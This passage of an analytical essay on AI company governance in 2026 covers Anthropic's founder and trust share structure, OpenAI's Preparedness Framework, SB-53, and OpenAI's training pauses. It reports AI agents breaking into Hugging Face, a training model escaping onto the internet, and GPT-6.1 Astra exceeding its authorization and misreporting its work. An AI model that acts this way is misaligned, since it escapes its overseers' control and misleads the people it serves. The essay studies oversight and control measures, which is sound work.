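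The arrangement has a sunset rule. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share 450 days later without paying for it. For example, if the number fell to two on 1 January 2030, the share would last until late June 2031. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. The trust would keep its own seats because Class T has no expiry date.

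### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. The company's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon, and that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

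Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust took much longer than planned to appoint a majority of the company's directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a timetable from 2024 under which the trust would elect two of five directors by July of that year and three by November. The trust reached a majority only on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, bringing its appointees to four of seven directors.

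That majority lasted until May, when Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026). The board then had three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust was entitled to a majority but lacked one, and he could have decided a tied vote on a pause.

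The trust itself also had an empty seat at the time of the October filing. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine leads a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
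- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

### Who must agree to what

The trust and the founders have no direct vote on most of what Anthropic does. The managers run the company, and the board supervises them. According to Popular AI, the filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

| Decision | Board | Trust | Founders' share |
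|---|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing the majority of directors | No vote | Decides | No vote |
| Electing the other directors | No vote | No vote | Decides, if a majority of founders agree |
| Removing the chief executive | Decides | Can act only through its directors | Can act only through the other directors |
| Changing the trust's powers | Must approve any change to the charter | Must normally consent | Votes on charter changes |
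| Selling the company | Must approve | Can act only through its directors | Can block, if a majority of founders agree |
| Changing the safety policy | Must approve | Has a right to be consulted | No vote |

The entries on selling the company and changing the charter follow Delaware's general rule, under which directors approve a proposal before shareholders vote on it. Anthropic's own charter may require more. Loops found that the pre-listing charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice would give its directors time to object.

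A sale therefore needs support from both the trust's directors, who can refuse to put it to a vote, and the founders, who can vote it down. A bidder could not bypass either group by buying shares on the market, because even all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, or replace directors who refused. The founders cannot use a shareholder vote to keep him in the job, although they could re-elect him as a director after he lost it.

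### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trust's control of the board is secure only if the trust's powers are hard to change. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. The LessWrong post on the trust's possible powerlessness raised this as a concern because outsiders did not know how large the supermajorities had to be, and a few investors owned much of the company.

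Loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Loops supposed that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

The listing probably gave the founders and employees a joint power to overrule the trust, but its exact terms remain unconfirmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Other descriptions are consistent with this. Popular AI says Class E votes on "specified protections", and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an earlier report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.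 Libnanews says the rules for Class T have their own conditions for amendment. None of these descriptions establishes what majority of employees the founders would need, or whether an override could abolish the trust or only reverse a particular decision.

The size of that majority would matter. Suppose Anthropic had 5,000 employees with one vote each, and 1,500 of them, including most of the safety staff, wanted to keep the trust as it was. If the founders needed half the employees, they would win easily. If they needed 80%, the 1,500 could stop them. The trust would be a veto player under the 50% rule only when most of the staff supported it, while under the 80% rule it could survive with the support of a minority.

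A vote of this kind would also make employees' informal power formal. The letter that OpenAI's employees signed in 2023 had no legal force, but under an override by founders and employees, the signers of a similar letter might have enough votes to win. That would avoid five days of chaos like OpenAI's, but it would also remove the protection an independent board provides when the chief executive is popular and the board is not.

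### If the trust's directors want a pause

Suppose tests on a new model in 2027 alarm the trust's appointees, who want to halt training for six months, but all seven founders think the evidence is too weak. If the board still has seven seats and the trust has filled four of them, its appointees can order the pause by four votes to three. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to block it, because the question does not go to shareholders, and they cannot remove the four appointees.

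The founders could try to persuade one of the four, which would reverse the result. They could also ask the trustees to replace a director, or ask employees to join an override if the rules permit it. But their greatest power probably comes from their jobs inside the company. Besides the Amodeis, they include the chief compute officer, the chief science officer and the chief architect. A board can order a halt to training, but these people and their staff would decide in practice which experiments count as training. They could carry out the order in full or look for exceptions, and the directors might find it hard to tell which.

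The directors could then dismiss Dario Amodei, but they would face the same problem as OpenAI's board, since the other founders might leave with him and take many researchers with them. The founders have worked together since they left OpenAI, so the directors would be less likely to find a successor among them than if management were divided.

A six-month pause in training would put everyone under financial pressure. Observer reports that Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic would still owe this money during the pause. The pause would not bankrupt the company immediately, because it could keep selling its existing models, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering. Falling behind competitors for six months would do the company more harm than the bills.

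Employees would see that cost in the share price every day. But over time, the listing may make some of them more willing to accept a pause. OpenAI's staff signed their letter while a large share sale was in doubt. An Anthropic engineer who has already sold enough shares to buy a house has less to fear from a fall in the price.

The trust can also refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies mainly on what rivals would do anyway. The founders might well use that argument against a pause. The trustees could refuse without waiting for their directors, but the board could take this power away, so the power also depends on the four directors staying united.

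### If the founders want a pause

Suppose the founders are alarmed and the trust's directors are not. The directors might think a pause would give China a military advantage or needlessly delay medical research. The founders run the company, so they can stop training the same day. The board could vote four to three to order them to resume, but it would have to find people able and willing to do the training.

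It could appoint a new chief executive from outside. That person would need the help of researchers loyal to the founders, and the founders could still elect the other three directors and block any sale or change to the charter. The trust's directors would probably accept a pause of a few months rather than risk all this, though they might bargain over its length or insist that Anthropic keep releasing improvements to its current models.

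The founders' control lets them act on their present views, for example through a temporary pause, much more easily than it lets them bind themselves or their successors to those views, for example through a promise to pause in future. To restore something like the 2023 pledge, they would need a majority of the board to amend the safety policy, and that majority would have to include at least one of the trust's directors. They would also need a way to stop a later board from removing the pledge again.

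### What the filing tells investors

Anthropic warns in its filing that people who buy its Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, lists related risks: the structure may obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors, and the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

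The warnings about safety are general. According to NDTV Profit, the company tells investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a near-term cost to shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in an early copy about decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Admitting a possible conflict with long-term interests is notable because companies usually defend expensive caution as profitable in the end.

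These statements make a pause easier to defend, because a shareholder who loses money when Anthropic delays a model will struggle to claim that nobody warned of this. They do not by themselves make a pause more likely, since a board that never delayed anything could use the same wording. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing. He also reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors, and a long pause would interrupt that work.

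### Protecting the mission and protecting the founders

The case for the structure is that a listed company with ordinary shares would face heavy pressure to put returns first. Investors who disliked a costly delay could elect new directors, and the directors would know it. Such investors cannot do this at Anthropic, and neither can the suppliers that hold billions of dollars in Class N shares. In Putnam's terms, the structure reduces the risk of involuntary defection, because the leaders no longer need shareholders to ratify an expensive safety decision.

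The founders' voting control does much less to stop them from choosing to abandon safety commitments. They keep that control whether they use it to protect the mission or themselves, and some of them helped to remove the pause pledge. Spreading the vote among seven people is better than giving it to one, as some other technology companies have done. But the seven may not disagree often enough to restrain one another, since two are brother and sister, all hold senior jobs, and each still owned shares worth more than $17 billion at the middle of the offer range.

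Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This should reassure investors who fear that founder control will ruin the business, although successful founders may also be the ones best able to demand extra votes. The data don't show whether founders keep promises that cost them money.

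The trust is supposed to check the founders, so an override by founders and employees would weaken it where it matters most. There is still a respectable argument for an override, because trustees may be wrong, and self-elected trustees whom nobody can remove could do great damage to a company they misunderstand. Fortune (2026) describes a similar problem at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could take political positions that damaged its owner, Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them. Requiring a high level of employee support for an override would be a reasonable compromise, since it would allow a correction when almost everyone inside agrees that the trustees have failed.

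Mowshowitz's other complaint is that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The filing says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees of October 2026 cover the last three well, but none of them made a career in AI safety. One of the original five trustees, the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano, did, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government. Without such a person, the trustees may struggle to judge whether to trust a reassuring test result, or whether a board candidate would know what to ask about it.

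Anthropic could reply that trustees choose directors rather than review test results, and that they can hire experts. People who know the field well are also more likely to have friends or former colleagues at Anthropic, or investments in it. A physicist and a central banker may be more detached, and both have experience with technical advice they could not fully check. This is a fair reason to have some outsiders among the trustees, but a fifth seat was empty in October, so the trust had room for both outsiders and people who know the field.

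The trustees' independence is also easier to establish than that of the directors they appoint, because only the trustees are barred from having a financial stake in Anthropic. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix whom the trust elected as a director, has a holding worth roughly $700,000 at the middle of the offer range. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. His own holding is trivial compared with his fortune, and he could not spend the fund's money on himself. Still, he would be one of the four people whose votes a pause needed, and the fund might lose tens of millions of dollars if he voted for it.

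## OpenAI's risk thresholds, training pauses and withheld model

Nobody has yet used Anthropic's share structure to order a pause. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and withheld a finished model, and it had a written rule that covered at least part of what happened. OpenAI's experience that year is therefore a better test than Anthropic's of whether a safety framework still guides decisions when they require sacrifices.

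### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of AI capability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

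Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A "High" model would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough for a Critical model.

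A decision to release a model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests with preset warning levels and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower, deeper tests by experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
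4. The group recommends release, further testing, or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has a lot of influence over the evidence but no veto. The company's leaders appoint its members and chair for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and lets employees request a summary, so there is a record if the chief executive overrules it. That makes overruling the group awkward if many employees care about the decision.

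The board's role comes last, and the framework does not require its approval before a launch, so a release goes ahead unless the directors intervene. The committee has had stronger legal grounds to intervene since the 2025 recapitalisation. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee's chair declined to say in November 2025 whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

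Changes to the framework follow the same process, so executives can make them without a board vote. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the company's safety policy.

### What happens if a rival is careless

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

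Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks and a rival with an equally capable model blocks 60%. Attackers would presumably use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 80% would add little danger. Two companies with this clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But a careless third developer could give both a reason to weaken their safeguards.

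OpenAI does not seem to have invoked the clause in 2026. But other companies' models can still affect its decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers them when it judges how much risk a release would add. OpenAI does not have to announce that judgement publicly.

### How California's law makes a framework enforceable

California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. They also may not make materially misleading statements about whether they are complying.

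Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $50 billion in autumn 2026, or roughly $1 million every ten minutes. The bad publicity from a lawsuit, and the internal documents it might expose, would probably deter executives more than the fine.

The attorney general also has to learn of a violation, and developers carry out most of a framework's steps in private. SB-53 therefore protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, that it has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. Other employees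 must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Safety staff are still in a much stronger position than the former OpenAI employees who feared losing their shares in 2024.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has treated a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB-53. Its highest level for cyberattacks copies the Critical threshold almost word for word, but the rule attached to it is looser. OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve further development if the risk is acceptable. The section on safeguards contains no requirement to halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable standards.

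OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. Breaking the framework's strictest rule might therefore not violate SB-53, unless the company misled the public about it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to the newer Frontier Governance Framework.

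### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

These rules had their first public test in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB-53, by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. In its view, the model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. OpenAI said it had found no such ability, based on indirect tests and the Safety Advisory Group's judgement. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

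The critics' reading fits the text better. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and it doesn't make this requirement conditional on autonomy. The words OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", come from the description of the risk in the next column. Another passage requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical in any category.

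OpenAI could have reached the same decision within the rules. An appendix to its framework accepts evidence that a model cannot act autonomously as one way to show that misalignment would not lead to severe harm. If OpenAI's tests were good enough, it could have made that case in the required report and released the model. Any breach may therefore have been a missing step rather than a dangerous release. But a framework hardly binds a company that can decide after the fact which steps it requires.

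It is unclear whether California's attorney general looked into the complaint, and no court appears to have ruled on it. SB-53 lets an outsider settle such disputes, but OpenAI's interpretation stands if that outsider does nothing.

### The August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

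Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first.

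OpenAI has not said who ordered these measures. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, as saying that however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Research teams now had to satisfy safety requirements before they could use their computing power, whereas in 2023 the Superalignment team had to ask for computing power and often failed to get it.

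The framework explains the restrictions on Astra better than it explains the two-week pause. It requires OpenAI to review safeguards that seem not to be working, but it does not require a general stop after an accident. The Critical rule applied to Astra, or at least might have, and OpenAI followed it loosely. Some Astra training and testing continued because it already met the new requirements. OpenAI could argue that it had by then specified suitable standards, which would end the duty to halt. But it wrote those standards in a hurry, when it already had the model and wanted to continue.

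In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. But the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and had apparently not published a new version by early December.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. According to Business Today, Brockman later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security. There is no sign that a regulator ordered the pauses or that employees threatened to leave. Publicity must have mattered, since the victim was another company and the break-in was public, though OpenAI denied that it was responding only to that. Many staff probably supported the pauses. 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* relays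 a Financial Times report in which one insider described a sense of responsibility mixed with fear that the company was not ready.

### Astra's Critical rating and restricted release

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the host computer.

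OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating even though it brought extra work, which is one of the better pieces of evidence that the framework mattered. The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" is vague enough that a company looking for an excuse could have decided Astra fell just short.

In the post that confirmed the rating, OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. The large training run resumed on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed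 the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. Its framework did not set a Critical standard in advance, so nobody outside the company could compare the results with one.

OpenAI limited the release in ways that cost it some business. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A flagged task would stop for customers who connect their own software to the model.

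These restrictions fit the framework well, since it lists limiting access to trusted users among the acceptable safeguards. They also gave product teams much of what they wanted. Most paying customers could soon use a more capable model, and OpenAI could later sell security companies access to the dangerous abilities. A company's factions are more likely to accept this compromise than a refusal to release.

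### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's later account, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that training had only recently resumed, without internet access. The restart may have been gradual, or some work may have stayed on hold for longer than 11 days.

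This time OpenAI had a more precise rule. Under the monitoring system it introduced in August, an apparent breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Because the default is to stop, a research team that wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. The rule is also easier to follow than "sufficiently minimize" because it sets a deadline and everyone involved knows what should happen when it passes.

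But the rule covered only the activity that set off the alarm. OpenAI's leaders chose to stop the company's other advanced training as well, for more than a week. The pause delayed research, though much less than the years-long pause Anthropic's leaders had feared would have, and everyone at OpenAI could expect it to end once the engineers had fixed the network.

The following week OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain describing a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult.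 GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which is useful for difficult work but worrying in a model that can break into computers.

Jain cited a general standard for safety and alignment, not a threshold the model had crossed. OpenAI had already released a Critical model, so the framework did not rule out releasing another. It did require safeguards against a model exceeding its authority, and a poor result on that point would have counted against a launch, but the reviewers judged how poor it had to be. Jain announced the decision, though Altman or his delegate again had the final say. It is not public whether Jain's team recommended holding the model back and won the argument, or whether everyone agreed.

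Withholding a model that ignores its instructions also makes commercial sense. A law firm does not want an agent that opens files it was told to leave alone and then misleads the firm about what it did. Safety staff and product managers may therefore have agreed to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, at least once they had seen the test results. The decision would have been stronger evidence that safety commitments bind OpenAI's internal factions if customers had badly wanted the model as it was.

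This still left OpenAI without a new flagship for seven more weeks, although it did offer a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. While the older Astra was current, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on a broad index at a lower launch price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

Publicity made a release harder to defend. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had visited US government websites, and commentators were already discussing AI agents that ignored their limits. But OpenAI had little reason to expect the federal government to punish it for going ahead, because President Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears about the technology a "hoax".

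### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model was again rated Critical in cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. A model gets that rating if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. Under the framework, the rating requires only stronger security, so it did not prevent a launch.

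OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better results at lower cost and gives a price 20% below the first Astra's. The next day, the company published an account of how it manages risk. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

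The Safety Advisory Group's part in the new process is less clear. According to the post, OpenAI's judgements about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" allows for decisions that never reach either body. The 2025 framework is firmer, at least for releases, because under it the group receives the reports on every covered model. The wording OpenAI chooses for the version it is writing will affect whether such decisions have to go to the group.

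The company delayed its flagship, added some procedures and then released a successor that was stronger in most respects. A well-functioning framework should achieve roughly this result, but a company would probably have done the same if it had to wait for a month of bad news to pass and then wanted a product on sale before its main rival's stock market debut.

### Revenue and the dispute inside OpenAI

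Commercial pressure against caution had grown by late 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Mint, that OpenAI was missing its fourth-quarter revenue target. Annualised revenue had reached $50 billion at the end of September but was roughly flat through November, about 20% below the company's goal, which implies a goal of a little over $60 billion. Withholding the model may have contributed to the shortfall, but so may cheaper and better rivals, and there are no public figures on how much each contributed.

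OpenAI also wanted to attract investors. Bloomberg reported that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Every month without growth makes both the fundraising and the listing harder. The product side of the company could now easily estimate, in dollars, the loss from keeping a safety commitment (*C*).

In December Brockman told employees in a memo that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue". Revenue replaced the number of weekly users, so the memo did not formally demote safety. He also wrote that the company would "thread safety and security through everything we do" and should resist pressures that get in the way of its mission.

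The memo could still affect safety work by changing how computing power is allocated. Brockman argued that greater efficiency would let the company put more computing power "to revenue-generating purposes". Monitoring uses computing power without directly bringing in revenue, and experiments on future models are even further from earning any. Staff who want computing power for this work will find it harder to justify if their colleagues are judged on sales. In September, at the launch of the first Astra, Brockman had told reporters that safety "has to become our top priority". The two statements are compatible, but a manager allocating chips between projects has to choose which to prioritize.

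The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* connects Brockman's plans with an internal dispute, "a Showdown Over AI Safety". On 24 November, after talking to more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic found some unreleased models both more capable and harder to control. According to Exame (2026), which relays the report, the options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had decided to take either step for its whole next generation of models.

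Brockman defended the security sprint, and Altman said that he and Brockman both strongly opposed gradually handing control over to AI. Casting Brockman as the leader of a sales faction against a safety faction would therefore be too simple. Senior people can sincerely fear a technology and still want next quarter's revenue to rise, and they may not know which matters more to them until they have to give one up.

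### Pachocki's proposed limit

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits that none of them would cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress might then outpace safety work.

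He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Because perplexity falls as a model improves, a developer would have to stop training before its model's perplexity fell below the limit.

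Perplexity has some advantages over the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. Developers can calculate it throughout the main stage of training, before anyone knows whether the model can hack a browser. A number is also much less open to interpretation than "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project depended on which column of a table a condition belonged to, and a numerical floor would avoid that kind of argument.

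It would create other disputes. The result depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens, so companies would need a common method. Developers close to the floor would want their models to look less capable than they were, so an inspector would have to check that they had tested the real model. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at cyberattacks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki allowed for "other measurements", presumably for reasons like these.

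The proposal did not yet commit OpenAI to anything. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Altman endorsed the idea and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Without a specified limit, this support required little of him. It would mean more if he accepted a limit that OpenAI's next model was likely to reach.

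### Whether the framework bound OpenAI

The framework may have worked in 2026, since OpenAI had written down a threshold, found that a model crossed it, and accepted delays. Alternatively, a public accident may have briefly strengthened people who already wanted more caution. If so, they should have had the most influence just after bad news and less once attention moved on.

| Decision in 2026 | Nearest written rule | What came shortly before |
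|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, announced in August | Review safeguards that seem not to work | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Restrictions on Astra work from 7 August | Halt development of a Critical model until standards exist | Astra's test results, and the same break-in |
| Restricted release of Astra on 3 September | Sufficient safeguards before release | The Critical rating |
| Training pause after 20 September | Stop if an alarm is not shown to be false within 30 minutes | A model's escape onto the internet |
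| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | General standard for alignment, with no fixed score | The same escape and reports about government websites |
| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Sufficient safeguards before release | Seven weeks without a new flagship |

The timing suggests that the general pauses were responses to accidents, since both followed an escape. No rule in the framework determined how long they lasted. Only the handling of Astra clearly resulted from a threshold, and in that case OpenAI wrote the missing standards itself and met them within four weeks.

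Comparing Astra with GPT-5.3-Codex also suggests that the document's text was not the main influence on OpenAI's decisions. In February, before any public accident, OpenAI read an ambiguous safeguard requirement in the way that let it proceed. In August, with much the same leaders and the same document, it did more than the text required in several respects. The comparison is imperfect because Astra was far more dangerous, and a sensible company would take more care with it whatever the news. But if the text had been the main influence, OpenAI should have been stricter in February too.

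The view that an accident restrained OpenAI only briefly does not fit well with the company's later practices. In November OpenAI was still training its frontier models without live internet access, monitoring all internal use of models with tools, and requiring a review at each stage. These practices are burdensome, yet they continued after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that only wanted to get through a scandal could have quietly dropped some of them. Accidents often change organisations permanently because they lead to new equipment, jobs and routines that people then have an interest in defending.

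The framework probably also made the response stronger than an accident alone would have. OpenAI had already publicly agreed that a model with test results like Astra's deserved special treatment, so staff could argue about what the rule required rather than whether to have one. Karnofsky gives a similar account of how Anthropic's policy helped its safety officer with busy colleagues. The break-in also gave OpenAI's executives a reason to listen to cautious staff.

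Neither reading can be checked against a case where a threshold alone stopped profitable work in a quiet period. The rule for self-improvement may provide one. A model becomes Critical in that category if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The framework again requires a halt until suitable safeguards exist, so OpenAI would have to stop the most productive research it had ever done, possibly without an accident to justify stopping and with investors waiting for the listing.

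## Promises between rival companies: slowing development and admitting outside evaluators

Pachocki's common limit would work only if rival companies accepted it together. Employees of those companies had called for something similar four months earlier, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. By November the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators, and six companies had signed a looser version of that promise at the White House. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom dealt with outside organisations in their work. This case is closer to Putnam's model than the others because the leaders were dealing with rivals and their own staff at the same time.

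### The July letter

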